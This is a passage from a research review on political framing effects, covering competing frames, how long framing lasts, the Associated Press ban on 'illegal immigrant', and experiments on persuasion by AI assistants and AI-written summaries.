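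In most early experiments, each person saw only one frame, but in an election campaign or news debate people usually hear from both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested what difference hearing both sides makes.

The main experiment was about a proposal to limit urban growth. Beforehand, a separate group of people judged how persuasive various frames were. Preserving open space was a strong frame in favour of the proposal, and higher housing costs were a strong frame against it. Other frames were weak, such as the objection that voters lacked the competence to decide. Participants in the experiment then read different combinations of frames, while a control group read none.

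A strong frame on its own changed opinions, and a weak one had little effect. When people read strong frames from both sides, the effects roughly cancelled out, leaving opinions close to those of the control group. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong one had more influence, even if they read the weak one more than once. The weak frame could also backfire, pushing opinions further towards the strong frame's side.

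Chong and Druckman argue that someone who reads a single frame may accept its emphasis without considering whether it is relevant, while two conflicting frames give that person a reason to compare them. This explanation is consistent with the failure of the weak frames, although the experiment measured opinions and not the thinking behind them.

A "strong" frame is one that people in a pretest found persuasive, but the label doesn't explain why they did. A strong frame can also be inaccurate, because it may persuade by appealing to a prejudice or a popular symbol. Competition between frames therefore protects people from weak frames better than from misleading ones.

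Individuals may also change their views even when the effects of competing frames cancel out on average. If people hear both frames and each person adopts the one that suits their values, liberals and conservatives may move apart while the average stays the same. Sniderman and Theriault found some evidence of this. When they presented both sides, people's answers followed their general political principles more closely. They considered this an improvement because people were using the debate to work out which position matched their own views, though someone worried about polarisation might see it less favourably.

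### Conversation with other people

An opposing frame can also come from a friend or colleague. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had participants read an article that framed campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or limiting special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without talking to anyone. Others first discussed the subject in small groups. In some groups everyone had read the same version, and in others the members had read different ones.

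The framing effect persisted when people discussed the subject with others who had read the same version, but it disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two versions. Discussion therefore protected people only when someone in the group brought in the other frame.

The experiment made disagreement unusually easy to encounter, because participants in the mixed groups had just read opposing articles and had to discuss them. Outside an experiment, people often discuss politics with those who agree with them, or not at all. The result shows the effect that mixed conversations can have, but doesn't show how common they are.

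### Who does the framing

A frame's effect also depends on its source. In another experiment about a Klan rally, Druckman attributed the article to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid known for celebrity gossip. The frame affected people's opinions only when it seemed to come from the *New York Times*.

Political sympathy may have a similar influence. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) ran two more experiments about a proposed Klan rally to test whether a frame works better when its source shares the reader's ideology. They concluded that shared ideology is an important factor, but acknowledged that the support for this was mixed when participants saw competing frames at once.

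Many users may consider an AI assistant as reliable as a good newspaper, which should make its frames more effective. But an assistant usually has no declared ideology, so users can't use its politics to decide whether to trust it. These experiments don't show how people treat such a source, because every source in them was a person or organisation with a reputation.

### Does a conversation with an assistant contain an opposing frame?

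An assistant's answer can contain both sides of an issue, but whether it does depends heavily on the model. In Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish tests, OpenAI's model usually gave both sides when the request was neutral, and Grok often didn't. Framing seems likely to work best when a user gets a one-sided answer in a private conversation, because nobody else is there to object.

Researchers have measured much less of what users do after the first answer. A user can ask for the strongest case on the other side and get it in seconds, which is easier than finding an opponent to talk to, but the idea that many users do this is only an assumption. People have little reason to ask if the first answer already seems complete, and those who do ask may already have been suspicious of the frame.

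It is also an assumption that an opposing frame from the same assistant works as well as one from another person. In Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, the opposing view came from someone who could reply and who may have seemed sincere. An assistant that writes a counterargument on request may seem to be performing a task, but it may also present the opposing case better than most people could. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same framed answer and then the same counterargument, either from the assistant or from another participant.

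Users also meet other wordings in the news and in talk with other people, but nobody has established how often they meet an opposing frame on the same subject soon enough for it to matter. Suppose a frame shifts opinion by a d of 0.26 and an opposing frame cancels that shift completely. If 60% of users meet an opposing frame before they form a view, the average shift is 0.26 × 0.4, or about 0.10. If only 20% do, it is about 0.21. Opposing frames are probably common on immigration or abortion and rare on a foreign police operation that gets one paragraph in the news.

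Widespread use of the same assistant could weaken this protection. If two colleagues ask it about a new law and it stresses the same consideration to both, their conversation resembles one among people who all read the same article. The resemblance is only partial, because the colleagues also bring their own experience and other reading.

Exposure to competing frames may protect people even less against milder wording. The experiments set one consideration against another, such as free speech against public order, and readers can easily see that the two conflict. A user who wants a balanced view of an interrogation policy will probably ask for the arguments against it. The assistant can supply good ones and still write "enhanced interrogation" throughout, so the user never sees the word "torture".

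## How long framing effects last and whether they add up

Most experiments so far have measured people's judgments within minutes of showing them the wording. But someone who reads "enhanced interrogation" in an assistant's answer in March may not have to take a position on interrogation until an election in November. By then, the effect matters only if it has lasted or later answers have renewed it.

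### News frames measured again later

The communication researchers Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese ran several of the main follow-up studies. In *Getting real* (2011), an experiment with 625 people, they measured opinions again one day, one week and two weeks after participants read a framed news article. They called the effects surprisingly persistent, especially among people with moderate political knowledge.

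A later Dutch experiment with 296 people gives clearer figures on how fast the effect fades. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time*, used articles about a proposal to spend more on care for the elderly. Some participants read a single article that stressed either the advantages or the disadvantages. Others read four different articles over two weeks, all on the same side. The table shows the gap in support between readers of favourable and unfavourable articles, on a seven-point scale:

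| Articles read | At the start | After two weeks | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Four, over two weeks | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

The effect of a single article fell from 0.45 to 0.13 after two weeks, about 29% of its original size, and none of it remained after six weeks. The 29% is a rough figure because each group had just over 60 people, and the margin of error around the 0.13 runs from below zero to slightly above 0.45.

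All of this fading came from readers of the favourable article, whose support fell from 4.65 to 4.18. Support among readers of the unfavourable article stayed at about 4.2 throughout. Either that article had no effect, or its effect didn't fade. A group that read a neutral article would have shown which, but the experiment had none.

Lecheler and colleagues also report that, among people who read four articles, only those with moderate political knowledge still showed an effect after six weeks. But the results give no real sign that knowledge made a difference. The estimated effects were 0.45 points for low knowledge, 0.47 for moderate and 0.48 for high, and only the estimate for moderate knowledge was precise enough to be statistically significant. It is still plausible that the effect lasts longest in the moderate group, because people who know little may not remember the frame and people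 who know a lot may have other information to set against it.

Other researchers have found shorter-lived effects. Lecheler (2010), in *Framing politics*, lists Druckman and Nelson's campaign finance experiment among the studies in which framing effects faded quickly. Differences between the issues studied may explain some of the disagreement. In their book chapter *The duration of news framing effects*, Lecheler and de Vreese note that effects seem to last longer on issues that get little news coverage, probably because people read little else about them in the meantime. An assistant's description of an obscure event might therefore affect users for longer than its description of a famous one.

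### When an opposing frame arrives later

In Chong and Druckman's urban growth experiment, strong frames from both sides roughly cancelled each other out when people read them together. Outside an experiment, people often encounter the opposing frame days or weeks after the first.

Lecheler and de Vreese tested this with 1,324 people in the Netherlands. Participants read an article that presented Bulgaria and Romania, then new members of the European Union, as either an economic opportunity or an economic risk. Some read a second article, with the same frame or the opposite one, after 15 minutes, one day, one week or two weeks. The Dutch press printed almost nothing on the subject in the meantime.

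The averages in Lecheler's thesis make it possible to calculate how far apart the groups were before and after the second article. Each gap below is the average support of people who first read about opportunities minus that of people who first read about risks, again on a seven-point scale:

| Delay | Same frame twice, before and after | Opposite frame second, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.31 and 1.31 | 1.39 and 0.53 |
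| One day | 1.25 and 1.69 | 0.82 and −0.11 |
| One week | 1.53 and 1.78 | 1.06 and −0.06 |
| Two weeks | 0.80 and 0.79 | 1.08 and −0.43 |

Lecheler and de Vreese conclude in *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, the published version of the study, that the latest frame has the strongest impact, which is a little too strong for these averages. After 15 minutes, the first article still had the stronger effect. After a day or a week, the two articles roughly cancelled out. People leaned towards the second article only after two weeks, and with groups of 25 and 33 people, that could be chance. The pattern still makes sense if the first article's effect fades while the second one is fresh.

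In a 2008 study with a three-week follow-up, Chong and Druckman found that people tend to follow the most recent frame, even if it is weak. Weak frames usually fail when people read both sides at once, but people who receive the frames weeks apart may never compare them. *The duration of news framing effects* reports that Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) found that repeating a frame matters little, and only if the frame is strong.

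Chong and Druckman report in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who are motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tend to defend them against later ones. For most others, a news report that says "torture" could undo much of the effect of an assistant saying "enhanced interrogation" the week before, and the assistant's next answer could undo much of the news report's effect.

### Whether repetition strengthens a frame

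Repeating a frame had different effects in the two Dutch experiments. In Lecheler and de Vreese's study of Bulgaria and Romania, a second article with the same frame generally maintained the first article's effect without strengthening it, though the effect could grow when the delay was short. In the study of care for the elderly, four articles more than doubled the gap, from 0.50 to 1.12 points, and almost half of the larger gap remained four weeks after the last article.

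One difference is the number of articles. Another is that people who answer the same questions 15 minutes apart may repeat their earlier answers, which would hide any growth at the shortest delay. The larger effect is also uncertain because it comes from groups of only 52 and 65 people.

The growth in the elderly care study came mainly from the unfavourable articles. Support among their readers fell from 4.33 to 3.92 after four articles, which was statistically significant. Among readers of the favourable articles it rose from 4.83 to 5.04, which could be due to chance. Lecheler and colleagues suggest a negativity bias, meaning that negative messages affect political opinions more than positive ones do.

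An assistant that avoids harsh words repeats less negative descriptions, and the evidence that repetition strengthens their effect is weaker than it is for more negative ones. An assistant that habitually uses harsh words might therefore change opinions more.

The articles also framed the proposal by giving several arguments for or against it, not just by repeating a word. The best experimental evidence that the effects of repeated exposure add up therefore partly reflects the effect of those arguments.

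### Follow-ups of conversations with AI

Researchers have also followed up with people who talked to a chatbot, usually one instructed to persuade them. Early results were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of voice conversations and audio clips with over 3,800 people in the United States. After a week, the effect on party preferences was close to zero, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. In the same year, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present at a two-month follow-up.

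Newer studies give a wide range of figures:

| Study | What people did | Delay | Effect at first and later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Talked with a chatbot that represented the other party | 1 week | d of 0.46 and 0.05 | 11% |
| Teng and colleagues | Discussed misconduct with a chatbot that argued for leniency | 14–16 days | 0.50 and 0.67 points out of 9 | All of it |
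| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Discussed politics with a persuasive GPT-4o | 1 month | Not comparable in points | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discussed British policies with a persuasive AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 and 1.9 points out of 100 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discussed the same policies with a human persuader | 5–10 months | 7.3 and 0.4 points out of 100 | 5% |

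*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest decay. In the final experiment, with 1,104 Democrats, talking with a chatbot that played a Republican made people warmer towards Republicans, but most of that warmth was gone after a week. When the researchers combined these results with those of an earlier experiment, the remaining effect was small but statistically significant (d = 0.12).

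In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong people consider an act, which is the outcome that matters most here. Participants rated misconduct such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant rated the act as more than moderately wrong, and for strictness if they rated it as less wrong than that. The researchers describe the effect as growing over the two weeks after the conversation, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

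Only 47 people completed that follow-up. The design also pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, the lasting effect on moral judgment needs to be replicated because the study was so small. The chatbot's arguments for leniency also had no significant effect on how much punishment people wanted.

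In larger studies of political persuasion, the effects fade substantially but not completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months, longer than any earlier study of AI persuasion. The AI's effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' was not. In a separate test, the AI had raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

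These figures are a poor guide to how long a single word's effect lasts, because the conversations with persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had a median length of 14 minutes and contained about 37 checkable claims each.

### Why an argument may outlast a word

A frame can affect people by bringing a consideration to mind or by teaching them something. Lecheler cites research suggesting that an idea soon stops coming to mind so easily, while people take much longer to forget information they have learned. Someone who has learned that a policy would cost £2 billion can recall that figure months later. Someone who has read "enhanced interrogation" may have nothing comparable to remember, unless the phrase made them believe the methods were mild.

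Thinking about a message should also make its effect last longer. *The duration of news framing effects* concludes that deep processing does this, and a user who argues with an assistant for ten minutes has to understand its reasons and answer them. Most readers presumably pass over a word like "undocumented" without a thought, so its effect should fade sooner.

The AI experiments support part of this explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Information therefore seems to make a conversation more persuasive. The experiment doesn't show that information makes the effect last, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Lira Luttges and colleagues concluded that information, more than friendliness, distinguished the chatbots from those in the control group,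 yet most of the warmth was gone within a week.

None of the follow-ups in the experiments described here tested a loaded term on its own, so none compared how long its effect lasts with how long the effect of an argument about the same subject lasts. It is reasonable to guess that the effects of arguments last longer, but these experiments haven't tested that.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

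Even an effect that fades can add up if people meet the same word often enough. Suppose that each exposure shifts a judgment by s, and that a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure. The shift is s after the first exposure, s + rs after the second and s + rs + r²s after the third. As this continues, the total settles at

total = s / (1 − r)

At that level, each exposure adds exactly as much as fades before the next one.

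If each exposure shifts a judgment by 0.02 standard deviations (s = 0.02), the shift is half the average effect of individual metaphorical expressions. When half of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure (r = 0.5), the total levels off at 0.04 standard deviations and passes nine-tenths of that by the fourth exposure. When 90% survives (r = 0.9), the total levels off at 0.20 and takes 22 exposures to reach nine-tenths of that. In an evenly divided public, the smaller total would raise support for a policy by about 2 percentage points and the larger one by about 8.

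The total depends heavily on r, which is higher for people who ask about the subject more often. If 29% of an effect survives two weeks, as with the single article about elderly care, and it fades at a steady rate, about 92% survives a day and 54% a week. The total would then be 0.24 for someone who meets the word every day, 0.04 for weekly exposure and 0.03 for exposure every two weeks. A journalist who covers migration might reach the highest figure, but most people don't ask an assistant about migration every day.

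The elderly care experiment allows a rough test of this model. Starting from a gap of 0.50 points, and assuming that every article had the same effect, the model predicts a gap of 1.07 after the fourth article. The actual gap was 1.12, though with so few participants, the close match is probably partly luck. The model also predicts that only 0.09 points would remain four weeks later, but the actual gap was 0.48, so repetition may have slowed the fading.

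The study of Bulgaria and Romania fits the model badly. A second article after 15 minutes left the gap of 1.31 points unchanged, though the gap should have roughly doubled if effects added up. One day later, the gap was 1.69 points, while the model would predict about 2.4. If each exposure mostly renews the effect of the last one, the total will stay close to s however often people see the word.

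### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the tenth exposure has as much effect as the first. *The duration of news framing effects* instead describes diminishing returns from repetition, and the Bulgaria and Romania study also suggests them. If each exposure has only 80% of the effect of the previous one, then with an s of 0.02 and an r of 0.9, the total effect peaks at about 0.05 after six exposures and then declines. Under this assumption, the total effect would be almost zero after years of exposure to the same euphemism.

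People may also learn to discount a word, or even react against it. Lecheler and colleagues cite persuasion research in which agreement with a message began to fall after as few as three repetitions. Their own participants showed no such reaction after four articles, perhaps because people don't expect news articles to try to persuade them. Users may not expect this of an assistant either. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a finding that people consider AI sources less biased and less intent on persuading than human ones. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as the neutral one.

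Opposing words would weaken the effect too. If a share p of the words someone meets are mild and the rest are equally strong in the harsh direction, the total becomes

total = s(2p − 1) / (1 − r)

The 0.20 falls to 0.10 when three-quarters of the words are mild, and to zero when half are. A single opposing article about Bulgaria and Romania was also enough to close the gap after a day. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review, likewise found that most studies report effects beyond the first exposure, but that how long those effects last depends heavily on competing frames.

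However, people partly choose what they read next. Lecheler and colleagues describe an experiment by Druckman, Fein and Leeper in which people who had seen one frame sought it out again and were more likely to dismiss competing frames later. A user who keeps returning to the same assistant wouldn't need to seek out a frame to see it again.

It is also doubtful that r is fixed. If about 39% of the effect of an AI conversation survived each month, less than a hundredth of one percent would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that most of an effect fades quickly and a small part fades very slowly.

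Accumulation would be more of a concern if part of each shift faded slowly. If 14% of a 0.02 shift never faded and each exposure left the same amount behind, 100 exposures would add up to 0.28, more than the formula's 0.20. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that there are no diminishing returns and that the effect of a single word lasts as long as that of a long persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

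### Following an assistant's users for weeks

No published study appears to have controlled an assistant's word choices and tracked users' judgments for weeks or months. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 also found none.

Some researchers have run experiments of the right length on other questions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, challenging or neutral version, while a fourth group had no AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, that randomly assigned people to daily personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with AI and measured whether they came to prefer AI over humans. Neither experiment controlled which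 of two competing words the AI used.

The same designs would work for vocabulary. Researchers could give everyone the same assistant and have a program insert "enhanced interrogation" for one group and "torture" for another, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. They could ask participants for moral judgments every week, and again a month after the last conversation. The weekly judgments would show whether the effect grows or levels off, and the final ones would show how much of it lasts.

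Such a study would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between them. That is slightly more than a quarter of the sample in the three-week flattery experiment. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, it would need about 9,800 people in each group.

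## What happened when a news agency banned a loaded term

The closest real precedent for an AI assistant changing its vocabulary comes from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose articles newspapers and broadcasters across the United States often run with little or no change. In April 2013, the AP stopped using the term "illegal immigrant". Support for restrictive immigration policies then fell slightly in places where local newspapers relied more on AP articles, compared with places where they relied on them less.

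### The ban

AP publishes a stylebook that many smaller newspapers treat as their default. The stylebook had recommended "illegal immigrant" since 2004, according to Poynter (2011), a journalism institute. In October 2012, an AP editor defended the term in a memo to staff. Six months later, the agency restricted "illegal" to actions, so its writers could say that someone was living in the country illegally but could not call that person an illegal immigrant.

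In AP's announcement, which Colford published as *‘Illegal immigrant’ no more*, executive editor Kathleen Carroll said the agency wanted to be consistent. It had been removing labels elsewhere, for example by writing "diagnosed with schizophrenia" instead of "schizophrenic". Carroll told Poynter that pressure from advocates had not influenced the decision, though Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ or something else?* (2014) described the decision as a clear concession to them.

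AP also rejected the milder label "undocumented" as imprecise. *USA Today* dropped "illegal immigrant" the same month but allowed "undocumented immigrant", according to a staff memo in LexisNexis' *USA Today Drops the I-Word* (2013). Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* still preferred the old term at the end of 2014.

### How the study worked

The ban reached some readers much more than others. A newspaper that relied on AP articles for its immigration coverage would lose the term almost automatically, while one that wrote its own could keep using it. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, the economist Milena Djourelova (2023) compared opinion before and after the ban in places with more and less exposure to AP text.

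Djourelova first measured how much each outlet relied on AP by counting how many of every 1,000 articles it ran before the ban both mentioned immigrants and came from the agency. Many newspapers don't credit AP when they reprint its work. Even among articles whose opening was almost identical to an AP dispatch, no more than 60% named AP as the source. Djourelova therefore also used a program to compare the opening of each article with the agency's dispatches from the previous day, and counted the article as copied if more than half of the text matched.

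Djourelova then averaged the newspapers in each county, giving more weight to those with more readers, and linked the counties to a large national survey. The main analysis covers about 192,000 respondents in 2,143 counties. In simplified form, it estimates

support = county average + year average + β × (after the ban × reliance on AP)

with adjustments for things like respondents' age and education. The county average removes lasting differences between places, and the year average removes changes that affect the whole country. What remains, β, shows whether opinion changed more where newspapers relied more on AP. For example, if support for tighter borders fell by 5 points in a county with many AP articles and by 4 points in one with few, the study would attribute the extra point to the ban.

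### How far the ban spread

In the average outlet, the share of articles mentioning immigrants that used "illegal immigrant" fell from about 25% before the ban to about 14% afterwards. Much of that fall also happened at outlets that made little use of AP. Pew Research Center's *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ ‘unauthorized’* (2013) found that four common terms containing "illegal" had already fallen from 82% of newspapers' labels for these immigrants in 1996 to 57% in April 2013.

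Use of the term fell more at outlets that relied on AP. *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2020), an early version of Djourelova's study, put the extra fall at 28%. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, the share of articles using the term fell by 7.2 percentage points more at outlets with above-median reliance on AP than at the others, or 29% of the average before the ban. For daily print newspapers alone, the extra fall was 4.5 points, or about 15%.

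In print newspapers, almost all of this change came from copied articles. The papers' own reporters hardly changed their vocabulary in response to the ban. Even right-leaning newspapers ran AP articles without the term while still using it in their own. So a common supplier can change the words readers see without persuading any editor that the new wording is better.

### How much opinion changed

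After the ban, support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more in places where reliance on AP was one standard deviation higher (margin of error roughly 0.3 to 1.2 points). The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) puts this at about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. On an index of all the survey's immigration questions, the shift was about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

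These figures compare places that received different amounts of AP text. They don't measure the effect of replacing the term everywhere, since AP supplied only about 4% of the articles on immigrants in daily newspapers. The method also can't detect any effect that reached the whole country equally, for instance through national newspapers that followed AP's example.

In the working paper, frequent readers accounted for the effect, as one would expect if reading the news caused it. The effect was also stronger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, according to the published article. This fits the experiments, where words seemed to matter most to readers who had little else to base a judgment on.

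Djourelova found no significant effect on answers to nine questions about other subjects, including abortion, gay marriage, military intervention and the economy. The ban also had no significant effect on Republican vote shares in presidential, Senate or House elections, so this is another case in which wording seems to have changed opinions but not behaviour.

### Could something else explain the change?

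AP-reliant places might already have been moving in a more liberal direction. The yearly results make this less likely. The table shows how far support for border security differed from its 2012 level for each extra standard deviation of reliance on AP:

| Survey year | Difference from 2012, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −0.3 | No |
| 2011 | −0.3 | No |
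| 2013 | −0.3 | No |
| 2014 | −1.2 | Yes |
| 2016 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 2017 | −1.4 | Yes |

There is no sign of a decline before the ban, but three earlier surveys are too few to rule out a slight trend. Relative support also happened to be highest in 2012, which makes the later falls in the table look a little larger. The main estimate avoids this by using all the earlier years as the baseline.

The effect was still present four years after the ban, but readers in these places were still getting AP articles without the term, so we can learn little from this about how long a word's influence lasts once people stop seeing it. The growth between 2013 and 2017 could mean that the effect of repeated exposure adds up, but the yearly estimates are too imprecise to show this.

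AP could also have changed its coverage in other ways at the same time, so Djourelova checked the volume of immigration coverage, its positive or negative tone, and its similarity to the language of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. With the banned term and its substitutes excluded, none of these changed noticeably at AP-reliant outlets. The measure of partisan language is rough, though. When Djourelova tested it on members of Congress, it captured only 29% of the variation in their ideology.

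The new stylebook entry also contained instructions that these measures could easily fail to capture. Writers were to specify wherever possible how someone had entered the country, such as by crossing the border or overstaying a visa, and to attribute any claim that someone had broken immigration law. If writers followed these rules, readers got different information as well as a different word.

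Places that rely on news agencies might also differ from other places in some way that affected opinion after 2013. To test this, Djourelova repeated the analysis with reliance on Reuters, which did not adjust its language until 2014 and did so less abruptly. The effect disappeared. Measuring reliance on AP two or three years before the ban gave similar results, so newspapers that happened to cut their own reporting just before the ban don't explain the finding.

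The most puzzling result is that the share of local articles using the term had almost no correlation with opinion after controlling for county, year and other differences. Djourelova finds an effect only after isolating the part of the change in this share that came from reliance on AP. One explanation is that the yearly share is a noisy measure, especially for small newspapers that publish few articles on immigrants. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but it would have to be severe to hide an effect as large as Djourelova's estimate.

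The size of this effect is hard to believe. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on AP removed the term from only about 1.7 in every 100 local articles that mentioned immigrants, yet support for border security fell by 0.8 points. At that rate, removing it from 10 in every 100 would lower support by about 4.5 points, even though only about 54% of respondents said they read a newspaper. The effect may be this large partly because broadcasters also use AP text, so people encountered the term less often in broadcasts too, which the newspaper data don't capture. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the amount of persuasion per article.

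### Why a survey experiment found so little

Merolla and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of "illegal" and "undocumented" in their survey experiment, but removing "illegal immigrant" from the news seems to have changed opinion. These results conflict less than they appear to.

A survey of 2,188 people, split between three labels, can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than 5 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-point difference would require about 61,000 people in each group. The studies also asked about different policies. Merolla and colleagues asked about legalisation and citizenship, while the clearest change after the ban was in support for border security. Djourelova's estimates for granting legal status are in the same direction but aren't statistically significant in any single year.

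The difference in baselines probably matters more. AP's writers mostly dropped the reference to legal status instead of rephrasing it. At the outlets that relied on AP, the approved phrases, such as "living in the country illegally", replaced only about a fifth of the lost uses of "illegal immigrant". So the typical reader saw just "immigrant" or nothing at all in its place, rather than "undocumented immigrant".

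That is a much larger change. Djourelova's appendix lists six survey experiments on labels for immigrants. In one, by Rucker and colleagues, answers were 9% less negative when people read "undocumented immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants", and 29% less negative when they read just "immigrants". As in YouGov's survey, part of that gap must come from people thinking of a different group. The AP case therefore combines the effect of a milder word with the effect of leaving out a fact, and the study can't separate the two.

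People may also react differently to seeing a word than to its absence. Protest against the term "illegal immigrants" may have affected the answers in YouGov's *What do Americans think about immigrants?*, but it is unlikely among newspaper readers, who would hardly notice that a familiar term was gone. They also read the news for years, while people in a survey experiment see the label for a few minutes.

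The survey in Djourelova's study kept using "illegal immigrants" in several questions after the ban, so the label in the questions can't explain why opinion changed more in some places than in others. Merolla and colleagues tested whether a label changes the answer to the question that contains it, while Djourelova tested whether people who had read different news answered the same question differently.

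### How an assistant differs from a news agency

AP text made up only a small part of what newspaper readers saw about immigrants. After the ban, readers of most newspapers still saw "illegal immigrant" in articles by local reporters. An assistant writes its whole answer, which reaches the user without passing through an editor. Someone who relies mainly on an assistant could therefore see only the term it uses, which would make the exposure stronger. But newspaper readers come across immigration stories whether or not they are interested, while many users of an assistant will rarely ask about the subject.

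Conversations with an assistant are also private, so a user can't see what it wrote to others. When AP changed its wording, by contrast, thousands of people read the same article, and anyone who thought the new wording hid something could complain to the newspaper. Private conversations can be persuasive, too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that models from four companies changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. The experiments measured the models' overall persuasiveness and don't show that their choice of labels has a similar advantage.

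AP sent the same text to every newspaper, regardless of how its readers talked. An assistant that echoes its users' terms could have less influence on average opinion than AP had, even if it reached many more people.

AP changed one stylebook entry, on a subject Americans had argued about for years. An assistant chooses words for a much wider range of subjects, including obscure events. AP's change had a stronger effect in places with few immigrants, which also hints that wording matters more on unfamiliar subjects, though a study of one term can't establish this.

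AP also announced its rule, listed the words it covered and gave its reasons. Newspapers could then reject it, and several did. Anthropic has published a general preference for neutral terminology, but users can't tell from this which words Claude will use, and a new model may use different ones without anyone having decided that it should. This also makes the effect harder to study, because Djourelova's method depends on knowing when the wording changed. Researchers could track changes by putting the same questions to every new model and counting the labels in its answers. If one release abruptly dropped a common term, they could compare opinion among heavy and light users of that assistant before and after the change. They would still have to account for other differences between the two models, which usually go far beyond a single word.

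## Experiments with AI-written text and AI writing assistants

No published experiment appears to have changed only an assistant's word choices and then asked readers for moral or political judgments. Some experiments with AI-written text changed the emphasis or the arguments along with the words, and others changed little besides the words but measured something else. Opinions shifted clearly when the text made an argument, less when the emphasis changed, and hardly at all when only the words changed.

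### AI summaries of historical events

The experiment closest to ordinary use of an assistant tested summaries that GPT-4o wrote without political instructions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

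The accounts came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which also wrote a liberal and a conservative version. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
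| GPT-4o, liberal version | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative version | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but both averages are about halfway between those stances.

The effect of the default summaries is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this alone would be weak evidence against an effect. But a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, and if the summaries affected none of the groups, they couldn't have affected the overall average. The most likely explanation is that the true effect is smaller than 0.14. The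 liberal version affected all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

The treatment mainly changed the emphasis of the summaries, with some changes in wording. The researchers kept the summaries factually accurate, but GPT-4o wrote each one from scratch and could choose which facts to stress. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, explain how they made an AI summary comparable with a human one in an earlier experiment on the strike. They gave ChatGPT five factual questions with answers and told it to include that information in about 500 words, but let it choose the rest of the content.

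Readers may also have learned more from the AI summaries. Karell and colleagues found that people who read them answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia, even when the summary had a political slant. Remembering more about why the workers went on strike might make someone more sympathetic to strikes.

Even if the default effect is real, it is an effect of liberal slant, which is different from milder vocabulary. A liberal account of a strike, for example, can use harsh words for the employers. The researchers also measured opinions only right after participants read the text.

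### Replacing only the charged words

The experiment that comes closest to testing wording alone is Feroz and Kunst's *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026). They took ten opinion headlines, each with a one-line description, from the left-leaning American news channel MSNBC, choosing those that conservatives had trusted least in a pretest. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotionally charged words with milder synonyms, under instructions to keep the facts, viewpoint and grammar.

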